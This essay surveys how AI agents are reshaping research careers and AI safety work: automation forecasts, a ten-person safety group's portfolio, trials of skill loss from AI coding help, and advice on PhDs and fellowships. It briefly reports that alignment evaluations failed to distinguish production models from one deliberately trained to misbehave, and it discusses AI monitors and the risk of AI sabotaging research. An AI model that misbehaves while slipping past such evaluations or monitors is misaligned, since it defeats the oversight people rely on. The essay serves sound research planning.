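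Suppose a problem needs 100 researcher-years of useful work, and AI will soon do 100 researcher-years of work a year. Before then, five people can spend one year on the problem. In the additive model, they leave 95 researcher-years for the AI, which finishes in 0.95 years instead of one, or about 18 days sooner.

In the multiplicative model, suppose people currently understand the problem well enough to make 20% of the AI's work useful. The AI then produces 20 useful researcher-years a year and needs five years. If the five people spend their year understanding the problem better and raise that share to 30%, the AI needs three years and four months, so their effort brings the answer forward by 20 months. The rise to 30% is invented, but even a rise to 20.2% would save as much time as the same effort can save in the additive model.

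For someone who believes the additive model, Charbel-Raphaël's estimate looks reasonable, and they should mostly leave the problem alone and work on using AI safely or on gaining time through policy. Someone who believes the multiplicative model should instead learn as much as possible about the problems they want AI to solve, including long-term ones. According to the post, each unit of human understanding gained today will be worth ten times as much later. That figure is given without a derivation, as is Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold loss, so neither deserves much weight.

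One commenter on the post accepted the multiplicative model but thought that expertise was the wrong factor to increase, because a group's understanding of the problem doesn't help if the group can't safely use a stronger model. The commenter argued that research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided, would let everyone use stronger models at the same level of risk. The original poster answered that nobody can measure that level of risk scientifically. The commenter replied that it would be enough for a safety team to be equally worried about both plans. That seems adequate for choosing between two plans, though it would not show that either is safe.

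The experiments of 2026 suggest that the right model depends on the problem. On Chen and colleagues' scored problems, starting from human ideas didn't help the agents, so human understanding of possible solutions did very little to multiply their output, although human choice of the benchmarks mattered a lot. On Kirgis and colleagues' unscored questions, the agents pursued directions that the original researchers could have told them were poor. A few hours of good direction might have made much of that work useful, as the multiplicative model predicts, but nobody tested this.

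Pistillo and colleagues also quote a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This is consistent with people limiting the AI's output, but it doesn't show that they need a deep understanding of the problem. Many of the sessions may just be waiting for someone to return and approve a command.

The multiplier also won't last if AI becomes better than people at judging research. A researcher who spends two years becoming an expert supervisor benefits little if that job disappears six months later. So timelines matter in the multiplicative model too, because they determine how long the expertise stays useful.

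### What agents take over first

All of these positions depend on a forecast of which research AI will speed up first. Jan Wehner made one by comparing safety research with capabilities research, which is meant to make AI more capable. He rated five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors: task length, the need for new insight, available data, feedback quality, the need for compute, the risk of sabotage by the AI, and companies' commercial interest. He combined his ratings with those from three AI models and took a weighted average. A higher score means AI should speed up the area sooner.

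| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software around agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and running models efficiently | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Training after the main run | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for the main training run | 5.37 |
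| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

Wehner concluded that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. The exception is research on algorithms for the main training run, where researchers need so much compute that extra labour helps less. He spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take it lightly.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the quality of feedback. Without that factor, and with the other weights unchanged, the averages are 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. A researcher who speeds up training code sees the gain within minutes, while one trying to make a model honest has to argue about whether the test measures honesty. Wehner therefore recommends defining more safety problems so that researchers have a number to improve. If he is right about the importance of feedback, a good safety test could change the order in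 his table.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is research where people can check whether a number goes up. In normal science, such as most of biology, people have to interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or working out what could go wrong with a future AI system, people can only think and argue, and they have often disagreed for centuries.

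Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second group and is fairly optimistic about automating it, because companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI's work in other sciences, and the methods should carry over. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, but thinks automated empirical researchers could help there too, by improving the methods for evaluating it. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build safe, expert-level automated researchers without a major conceptual advance.

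Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about the step from experiments to conclusions. Physicists once believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and later experiments corrected them. But people who wrongly conclude that an advanced AI is safe may release it before any later experiment can correct them. Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research among the tasks that people systematically misjudge, which is a problem for any plan to have people do the steering while agents do everything else.

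Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work into narrower categories. In March he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, and open-ended technical work, such as designing a new evaluation, after that. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at formalisation, which is turning a vague worry into a precise question, with no larger change within 18 months. He expected judging which directions matter to be automated last. He recommended that funders stop paying mainly for implementation and instead fund people with good research taste and the tools to support them.

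His forecast about specified work looks about right eight months later. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the leading companies are close to handing all execution over to AI, while people still set the higher-level directions and make the decisions that are hard to reverse. Apollo wants governments to take this handover seriously and has some reason to emphasise its speed, but it relies mostly on the companies' own figures. The 18 months for formalisation run until September 2027, and even then it may be hard to tell whether that forecast was right, because Africa found almost no benchmarks for formalisation.

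His estimate that theory would lag empirical work by 6 to 12 months has held up less well. He based it partly on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the best model had solved 37.5% of the top tier in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, mathematics with a definite answer no longer looks safe from automation. Theory that consists of finding the right definition may still be safe, since FrontierMath doesn't test that.

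Wehner's order is harder to check, because nobody has measured the speed-up of safety research. METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up for Anthropic covers capabilities research and is far below his tenfold threshold. But his reasoning about feedback has held up well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) claim only that automation may soon be practical for failures that people can already measure, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the August study. Where good measurements exist, safety research seems no harder to automate than capabilities research, so whether a problem can be scored is a better guide to how soon it will be automated than which field it belongs to.

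These forecasts barely covered how soon companies would hand reviewing over to AI. Anthropic's monitoring models flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and Pistillo and colleagues report that people look at about 50 of them. These are checks for harmful behaviour, and much less is public about who judges the quality of the research. Still, a researcher who plans to specialise in reading agents' transcripts should expect AI to do most of the reading.

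### Whether AI narrows what people study

If agents make scored problems easier to solve, researchers may drift towards them. The largest relevant study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and used a language model to find the 310,957 that applied AI methods.

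To measure the range of topics, they had another model turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew batches of papers and calculated how far each batch spread:

knowledge extent = the largest distance from any paper in the batch to the batch's average position

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on problems close to the same popular result without engaging with each other's work.

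Hao and colleagues found that topics with more available data attracted more AI research, while a topic's original impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with how much it attracted. Researchers also had good personal reasons to choose topics with more data, since scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't.

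The 4.63% is a difference in distance between two groups of papers, not the share of topics that disappeared. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, and it leaves out computer science, where most AI research belongs. Most of the papers used older methods, such as programs that classify images. These need large datasets, whereas an agent that writes and runs code can work on a question with little existing data. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the most recent papers, but they call that analysis preliminary.

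Other evidence points partly the other way. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared over a million papers from 2004 to 2024 and defined creative work as both new and influential. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Researchers who used existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted AI to their own problem introduced more new concepts. Because the measure treats citations as a sign of usefulness, some of the advantage may just reflect the popularity of AI papers. The two studies are compatible, since individual papers can become more original while papers collectively cover a narrower range.

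The effect may reverse as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two economic models by Gans, in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it. Only very capable AI makes it worthwhile for them to work further from those areas. These results are theoretical, and they don't show which case applies to today's agents.

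No study has yet measured whether faster experiments draw AI researchers towards problems that are easy to score, but there is reason to expect it. Suppose a scored project produces a result worth 1 unit, an unscored project produces one worth 2, and each takes 20 days. The scored project yields 0.05 units a day and the unscored one 0.1. If agents cut the scored project to 6 days and the unscored one to 15, the scored project yields about 0.17 units a day and the unscored one 0.13. A sensible researcher would then switch to the scored project, even though the unscored result is still worth twice as much.

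Switching is right if there are plenty of equally good scored problems and nobody else is working on them. But everyone with an agent has the same reason to switch. If there is an even chance that another group will soon get the same scored result, that result is worth only about 0.08 units a day, and the unscored project is once again the better choice. A researcher should therefore count only the results that would not happen without them. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns of a similar distortion, in which scholars choose topics because the topics suit AI and using it will get the scholars noticed.

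The drift toward problems that are easy to score is particularly risky in safety, because those problems may not be the ones that matter. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from one deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents could raise scores on evaluations like these for months without making anything safer. Wehner's advice to create more measurable problems is still good, but much of the effort has to go into checking whether the measurements reflect safety.

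### A portfolio for ten people

A hypothetical safety group of ten researchers is planning its next year and can't agree about timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) includes two useful scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 or by the end of 2035. A third, for 2045, matters less for a one-year plan. The following allocation is illustrative.

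| Work | People if automation comes by 2027 | People if it comes by 2035 | Needed under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control of existing agents | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests, hidden data and pipelines for scored problems | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Definitions and written agendas | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Experiments that support the definitions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-term theory | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| An unscored question that few others study | 0 | 1 | 0 |
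| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Seven people have the same job under both forecasts. The group already uses agents, so it needs oversight in either case. Good tests let agents do scored work now and will still be useful if progress is slow. People who write definitions and agendas give future AI something to continue, as Nesov suggests, and give colleagues something to work on if that AI doesn't come. One person keeps doing enough hands-on experiments to notice when a definition is wrong, which answers Jenner's first doubt.

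Under either forecast, no researchers are assigned to tune methods by hand against an existing benchmark, since agents do that well and other groups will have them do it. No researchers are assigned to build a large software platform that no one needs this year either, because the engineering will be cheaper later.

The group still has to place three people. Suppose that a person's year on oversight reduces the risk of catastrophe by 2 units if automation comes by 2027 and by 1 unit if it comes by 2035. A year on theory is worth 3 units in the 2035 case. For 2027, apply Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold loss, which leaves 0.3. If q is the probability of the early date, the expected values are

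oversight: 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

theory: 0.3q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2.7q

These are equal when q is 0.54, so the three people should work on theory unless the group puts the probability of early automation above about 54%. If AI can continue the theory well enough to preserve half of its value, the threshold rises to 80%. If the theory keeps all of its value, as it might in the multiplicative model, theory is the better choice at any probability. The group's members may find that they agree about dates more than they thought, and mainly disagree about how much AI could do with an unfinished theory.

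Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the world that survives is a good one, which most people leave out but Forethought takes into account. It estimates that this world would be 30–50% better if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because the early date carries more risk of a few people seizing extreme power. Raising both values for the late date by 40% moves the threshold from 54% to about 62%. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and the estimate depends on political judgements that the group may not share. Forethought still thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately should plausibly concentrate on short timelines, because there would be no time to train others, while funders have more influence if automation comes later.

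Near the threshold, the group loses little by splitting the three people, and it learns something about both kinds of work. It should also decide in advance what would make it reassign them. If agents begin to produce papers that specialists would accept on unscored questions, the early date is more likely, and the theorists should write up their work in a form that an agent could use. If the companies stop selling their strongest models, an agenda will need a supporter inside one of those companies, and Jurkovic's advice about credibility becomes urgent. If another six months pass and agents still abandon good ideas after a few weak results, the group can put a third person on theory.

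## Learning research when agents run the experiments

Nearly all the jobs in that portfolio need research taste, which people used to acquire partly by doing the coding and debugging that agents now do. Using agents to test many more ideas should teach learners more, but they will probably also miss some learning because they write less code, fix fewer errors and see fewer raw results. Randomised experiments have measured some of that loss in programming. The evidence that learners gain from testing more ideas is still mostly the experience of people who train researchers.

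### How people acquire research taste

Research taste covers small choices as well as large ones, and small differences in judgement compound over a project. Someone who gets each of five decisions right 90% of the time gets all five right in 59% of projects, compared with 17% for someone who gets each right 70% of the time.

Mentors sometimes compare learning research taste to training a model. Beginners guess poorly at first and improve with examples, so how fast they learn depends on how often they get feedback. A bug or a badly designed experiment usually becomes obvious within minutes or days, but it can take months to find out that a whole project was a bad idea. Most people therefore become competent at running experiments long before they can choose good projects. They also tend to feel sure of their ideas well before that confidence is justified.

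A good mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, while testing just one might take weeks. The mentor will sometimes be wrong, but the learner gets feedback on far more ideas. Learners get more out of each conversation if they first write down what they expect the mentor to say. When the mentor's answer differs, they can restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees that they have it right.

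Papers are another source of examples. A learner can read only the motivation, write down the experiment they would run, and then read what the researchers did and found. But published papers mostly describe ideas that worked, so a learner finds out little from them about ideas that failed.

An AI reviewer is always available, but it may not be a good mentor yet. The one in Kirgis and colleagues' study mixed fatal objections with trivial ones. Beginners can't easily tell the two apart because they are still learning to make that judgement.

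### What more experiments can teach

How much a researcher finds out in a year depends on how many experiments they run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. Agents increase the number of experiments. Taste helps researchers choose better experiments, but it develops only if they learn from past ones.

A learner whose projects take three months each gets four lessons a year in choosing a project. If agents cut each project to three weeks, the learner gets about seventeen. That is 4.3 times as many, so the learner learns more each year as long as a short project teaches more than about 23% as much as a long one.

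If the agent picks the settings, runs the tests and writes the summary, the learner may remember only whether the idea worked. Karpathy's autoresearch runs about 100 experiments in a night, and someone who looks only at the best score in the morning learns at most one lesson from them.

Writing down a prediction before each project makes it easier to learn from the result and shows whether the learner's judgement is good. Suppose the learner predicts success or failure and is right about 70% of the time. Three correct predictions out of four are weak evidence of good judgement, because someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 31% of the time. Twelve out of seventeen is better evidence, since a guesser would do at least that well only about 7% of the time. If predicting and reviewing take one day per project, the learner completes about sixteen projects a year instead of seventeen,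 but the practice still seems well worth the time.

Agents also let learners test the ideas they rejected. Researchers normally never find out how a project they turned down would have gone. If an agent can carry out a rough version of it in a few days, the learner can compare it with the project they chose. This works only for small projects with a fairly clear result, but beginners should mostly be doing those anyway.

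The seventeen lessons are mainly about whether an idea works. Whether an idea matters depends on what other people do with the result, and agents don't make them read papers faster. A learner might therefore become very good at choosing three-week projects that succeed but stay bad at choosing a research direction to follow for two years.

Research taste also goes out of date. Intuitions about what would improve a 2023 model are not much use for 2026 models. If agents speed up the whole field as much as they speed up the learner, these intuitions go out of date faster, and some of the learner's extra practice only replaces them.

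### Learning an unfamiliar library with a chat assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known trial of what people stop learning when AI does the work. The 52 participants were programmers who used Python at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools, but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the study, calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for seven years or longer.

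Each participant had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, writing a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran and retrieving a set of records while handling the missing ones. Shen and Tamkin gave a random half of the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had the same instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code so that syntax errors, which are easy to fix with a web search, would affect the scores less.

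The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

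The study's design may also help explain why AI didn't save time. In a final pilot with 20 people, those with AI were significantly faster, partly because the others struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial. The pilot's AI group still did much worse on the quiz, so people with AI learned less both in the pilot, where they were faster, and in the main trial, where they were not.

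The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI. The people without AI also had more errors that come from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting a function and forgetting to wait for its result. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors themselves taught people how the library works. That is plausible, but they did not vary the number of errors separately, so they can't rule out other explanations.

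They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
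| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Weighted by the number of people in each row, the top three rows (twelve people) averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the bottom three (also twelve people) averaged 33%. The top half was also slightly quicker, averaging 23 minutes against 24, because debugging through the assistant slowed the bottom half. On this task, people who used AI thoughtfully do not seem to have sacrificed speed or learning.

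The 86% is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from two people. Participants also weren't assigned to the patterns at random. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming may have been more likely to ask good conceptual questions, and would have scored well without asking them. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. Testing that would require assigning people to the patterns at random.

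Some participants pasted the assistant's code, and others typed it out by hand. Those who typed it took longer but did no better on the quiz.

The trial covered one short task in one library, and participants took the quiz straight afterwards. A person who scored 50% that day might catch up after a week of using Trio at work, or the gap might grow. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it. The trial used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less participation from the user.

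### Building a program with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5-by-5 board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject the changes. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

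The students spent up to 50 minutes building the game, then answered twelve questions about their own code. Some were about which functions it contained, and others were about what a piece of code was for or what would happen if it changed. The students then had 20 minutes to extend the game, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone used the limited chatbot for this part.

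The agent users built the first version of the game faster and more accurately, but understood it much less, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They did slightly better at extending the game, but they had also started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent users did worse at the extension.

Balepur and colleagues measured whether people understood the program they had just made, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere, so their study isn't a replication of Shen and Tamkin's trial. Their result is more informative in one way, because both groups had some AI help. The students who still wrote the code themselves understood it better, so the harm seems to come from having AI write the code.

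For researchers, understanding their own code is often the more urgent problem. Someone who knows what the code should do at each step has some chance of noticing if the sparse attention never switched on. The agent users in this study could review every change and read a summary of it, but on average they still understood their code less well.

As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the students had different habits. Those who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the students who accepted changes file by file had also done better on a background quiz, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Students who gave the agent technical instructions, such as which page element should display a message, averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted in the task description.

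The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, slightly below those who pasted in the task description. That seems to contradict the good scores of people who asked for explanations about Trio. The groups are tiny and overlap, and people may ask for an explanation because they are already lost, but asking for one clearly doesn't guarantee understanding it. "First, explain the whole project" is also a much vaguer request than asking why one function has to wait for another.

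Background knowledge predicted understanding in both groups. It predicted the quality of the first version only among chatbot users, because nearly everyone with an agent produced good code. A supervisor who sees only a student's finished program could therefore miss that the student doesn't understand it, and the student could miss this too. Students who used the agent did report understanding their code less well, but they still preferred the agent. One said they rarely reviewed the changes despite knowing this would be "detrimental in the long run".

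Studies of other subjects suggest that the design of the tool matters too. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students. Access to a general-purpose GPT tool raised the students' scores during practice but lowered them once the tool was removed. A version with safeguards for teaching largely avoided the loss. Angelini and Lyrvall also describe an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which university students wrote better essays with ChatGPT but did not learn more about the subject.

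None of these experiments involved research. Together they are fairly strong evidence that people can do good work with AI and still learn less than if they had done it themselves. They provide very little evidence about research taste, which takes years to develop and which a quiz after an hour can't measure.

### Losing a skill that someone already has

An experienced researcher who stops debugging by hand might also get worse at it. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use AI to spot polyps (small growths in the bowel) during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured such a loss directly.

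In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, in the three months before the centres started using AI routinely and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had long experience, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it probably wasn't due to chance. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

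A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. However, the results are also consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

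The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After it was removed, their results were not significantly different from where they had started, after the same adjustment. They therefore showed no measurable learning from the AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes a small lasting improvement hard to detect.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when they were measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss might therefore be a temporary drop in attention while people are used to having help. A researcher who uses agents every day and occasionally has to read a result unaided is more like the Polish doctors. In a small retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in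 an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that training with AI improved the doctors' later colonoscopies.

Spotting a polyp on a screen is somewhat like noticing that a training curve looks too smooth, but it is very different from most research work. The medical evidence is a good reason for researchers to check their own skills from time to time, but it is too weak to justify doing large amounts of work by hand just to maintain them.

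### Where PhD students draw the line

Angelini and Lyrvall's study used a May and June 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, in which 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering and medicine rated their comfort with using AI for five research activities. About 52% were comfortable using it to summarise papers and 43% to keep track of new ones. Only about 30% were comfortable using it to design experiments, to collect and analyse data, or to write a research article.

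The students fell into four groups. The largest, with 44%, was fairly comfortable leaving the literature to AI but much less comfortable with the other uses. Another 34% were uncomfortable with all five uses, 16% were comfortable with all of them, and 7% mostly answered that they didn't know. Students in their first two years were comfortable with much the same uses as those further on.

The volunteers may not be typical of PhD students, and their answers are more than a year old. By late 2026, agents were doing much of the analysis that most of these students didn't want to hand over. The survey also didn't ask why they were uncomfortable, so it can't show whether they were protecting their own learning or didn't trust the results.

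The line is partly right as a guide to learning. Designing experiments and analysing data give a learner frequent feedback, so they are worth keeping. But a student who leaves all reading to AI loses an easy way to practise research judgement, which is to predict a paper's results before seeing them, because a summary gives the results away. The student would do better to let AI choose which fifty papers to skip, and then read the remaining five properly. The line also treats each activity as a single unit, but a student can design an experiment and have an agent criticise it, which is very different from approving a design the agent produced.

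### A practice routine

A learner can do by hand the parts of the work that seem to teach the most and leave most of the rest to agents. The following routine divides the work this way, with examples from the sparse-attention project.

| Step | What the learner does | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Write the central part by hand | Builds sparse attention for a text of 16 words, comparing each word with only four others, and fixes the errors without AI | Randomised experiments in programming; the amount is a judgement |
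| Predict each result | Writes down the expected loss of accuracy, how sure they are, and what result would make them drop the idea | Mentors' experience |
| Delegate the full version | Tells the agent which comparisons to skip and where in the code, then reads the changes file by file | Correlations in small groups |
| Explain it without help | Closes the agent, explains how the code skips comparisons, and says what would happen if one line changed | Judgement, based on what the experiments tested |
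| Review the choices | Compares predictions with results and asks whether luck, execution or judgement explains the difference | Mentors' experience |
| Work unaided now and then | Does one small experiment a month without an agent | Mixed medical evidence |

The hand-written part should be small. It exists so that the learner runs into the errors that show how the method works, and a 16-word text produces most of them. Half an hour alone with an error seems a reasonable minimum before asking for help, though no experiment has tested that number. After that, asking about the concept is probably better than pasting in the error message. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who repeatedly had the assistant debug for them were the slowest and scored the lowest.

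Some difficulties are not worth a learner's time. A learner who spends an afternoon on the cluster's job-submission system learns about that system, but an agent can handle it. Learners can also let the agent format plots, convert files and look up syntax from the first day, and nobody needs to retype the agent's code.

Learners should make predictions specific enough to be wrong. "Sparse attention will lose some accuracy" is too vague to be much use. A better prediction is "Sparse attention with 500 neighbours will lose between one and three points of accuracy, and I'm 80% sure." A learner who gets half of their 80% predictions wrong has found that their judgment needs work. A learner with a mentor can also write down the mentor's prediction and ask about it before the run.

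Explaining the code reveals gaps in understanding that the learner may otherwise not notice. Balepur and colleagues asked people what a piece of code was for and how the program would behave if that code changed, and learners can ask themselves the same questions. A colleague makes a better examiner than an agent because the colleague won't finish the learner's sentences. A learner who gets stuck should go back to the code, then try explaining it again later without looking at it.

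A learner can hand over a kind of work to an agent completely once they can check it. They can test this by having a colleague plant a bug in the agent's code, such as a setting that leaves full attention running. If the learner finds the bug within half an hour two or three times, writing that part by hand again will probably teach them little. This test is also a judgement, but it is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's trial, where the largest gap was on debugging questions.

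The routine should add little time. With the five checks on agents' results, the illustrative 20-day project took 12.6 days, including two for a person to rewrite the central code and replicate the main result. The learner's own version can serve as that rewrite, so it takes no extra time. Running both versions on the same 16 words would show immediately if the agent's sparse attention had never switched on. If predictions and explanations take two hours each over the project and the review takes half a day, they add one day in total. The project then takes 13.6 days, which is still about 1.5 times as fast as doing everything without AI.

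That calculation applies only to results worth replicating. If a learner is trying out ten ideas and expects to drop nine, writing each by hand would use up all the time that agents save. They could write the first by hand, predict the results of the other nine before delegating them, and replicate whichever idea they keep. A learner with a deadline in three weeks might postpone the hand-written part until afterwards. Both trials put people under time pressure, and many let the AI do the thinking, so it's safer to set a date for the postponed practice.

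Large choices need a slower version of the same habit. Each time learners pick a project, they can write down the two best alternatives and why they rejected them. An agent can sometimes test one of these immediately. For the others, learners can check after six months or a year whether anyone else tried the idea and what happened. This gives only a few lessons a year, and they are noisy, since another group may have failed because of bad luck or poor execution. The only faster way to learn which questions matter seems to be spending time with people who already choose them well.

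The strongest objection to this practice is that agents may soon do the checking too, which would make the learner's debugging skills obsolete. That possibility is a good reason not to spend a year mastering a particular library. But the routine takes about a day per project, and somebody has to replicate the project's main result anyway. Spending perhaps three weeks a year on a skill that turns out to be unnecessary is better than needing the skill, not having it, and possibly publishing a false result.

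## Choosing between a PhD, a fellowship and a research job

A beginner could follow that routine as a PhD student, in a fellowship or in a research job. The routes differ most in length, so the choice depends partly on how long the beginner expects human researchers to be needed.

### What each route offers

A PhD in computer science usually takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in much of Europe, while a fellowship takes months. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, runs for about three months, and some participants stay on for another six months or more. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds about four months of full-time research with mentors from the company. Both programmes change their terms between cohorts, so the current call may differ from what is described here.

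| | PhD | Fellowship | Research job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | One adviser for years, often shared with many students | Frequent contact with a mentor for a short time | A manager who also needs the work done |
| Compute and agents | Whatever the group's grants cover | A budget for one project | Usually the most, and unreleased models at some AI companies |
| Pay | A low stipend for years | Usually a better stipend, for months | A salary |
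| Choice of question | Wide, if the adviser allows it | Often from the mentor's list | Mostly the employer's |
| What remains if human research changes sharply | Broad training, and a degree of uncertain value | A few months' work and some contacts | Savings and experience, but perhaps no job |

A fellow still needs a PhD place or a research job afterwards, so a fellowship works best as a low-commitment way to try research and meet people who might later hire or supervise the fellow. Access to agents also matters more than it used to, because employees who can use an AI company's internal models practise with tools that a PhD student may not get for months.

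### Sohl-Dickstein's advice

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an early researcher on diffusion models (the method behind many image generators), now works at Anthropic. In June 2026 he gave a talk to young researchers at a Stanford conference on physics and AI. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026) has an abridged Chinese transcript. A conversation with a strong graduate student prompted the talk. The student expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, within three years, but a few minutes later was planning to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and apply for faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein thinks people who hold such a belief should let it change their plans.

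In a talk, Sohl-Dickstein warns against spending two years on a result that somebody else can then beat with one request to the newest model. He therefore recommends targeted, collaborative projects that move quickly. In an earlier version of the talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025), he said that this advice discourages open-ended exploration, "which I think is horrifying".

Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, gives students nearly the opposite advice. According to Entrepreneur's *He Left Google After 27 Years* (2026), he thinks the best problems take about five years and that two-year problems may be too simple to matter. Dean now runs a start-up that is trying to build an autonomous researcher, so he is aware of how AI could change research. A student could follow both pieces of advice by picking a five-year question and answering it through projects of a few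 months, each worth publishing on its own.

Sohl-Dickstein also argues that AI creates a risk no career choice can remove, so choosing a safe career mostly means giving up reward. This argument is weak if the risk affects all careers equally, because the safe career keeps its relative advantage. Suppose that if research carries on as usual, a safe career has a 90% chance of success and a bold one has a 50% chance, and that if AI upends everything, neither succeeds. With a 40% chance of upheaval, the chances of success fall to 54% and 30%, and the safe career is still 1.8 times as likely to succeed. The argument is stronger against careers whose rewards come late, such as a PhD followed by a postdoc and years of trying for tenure, because an upheaval is more likely to come first.

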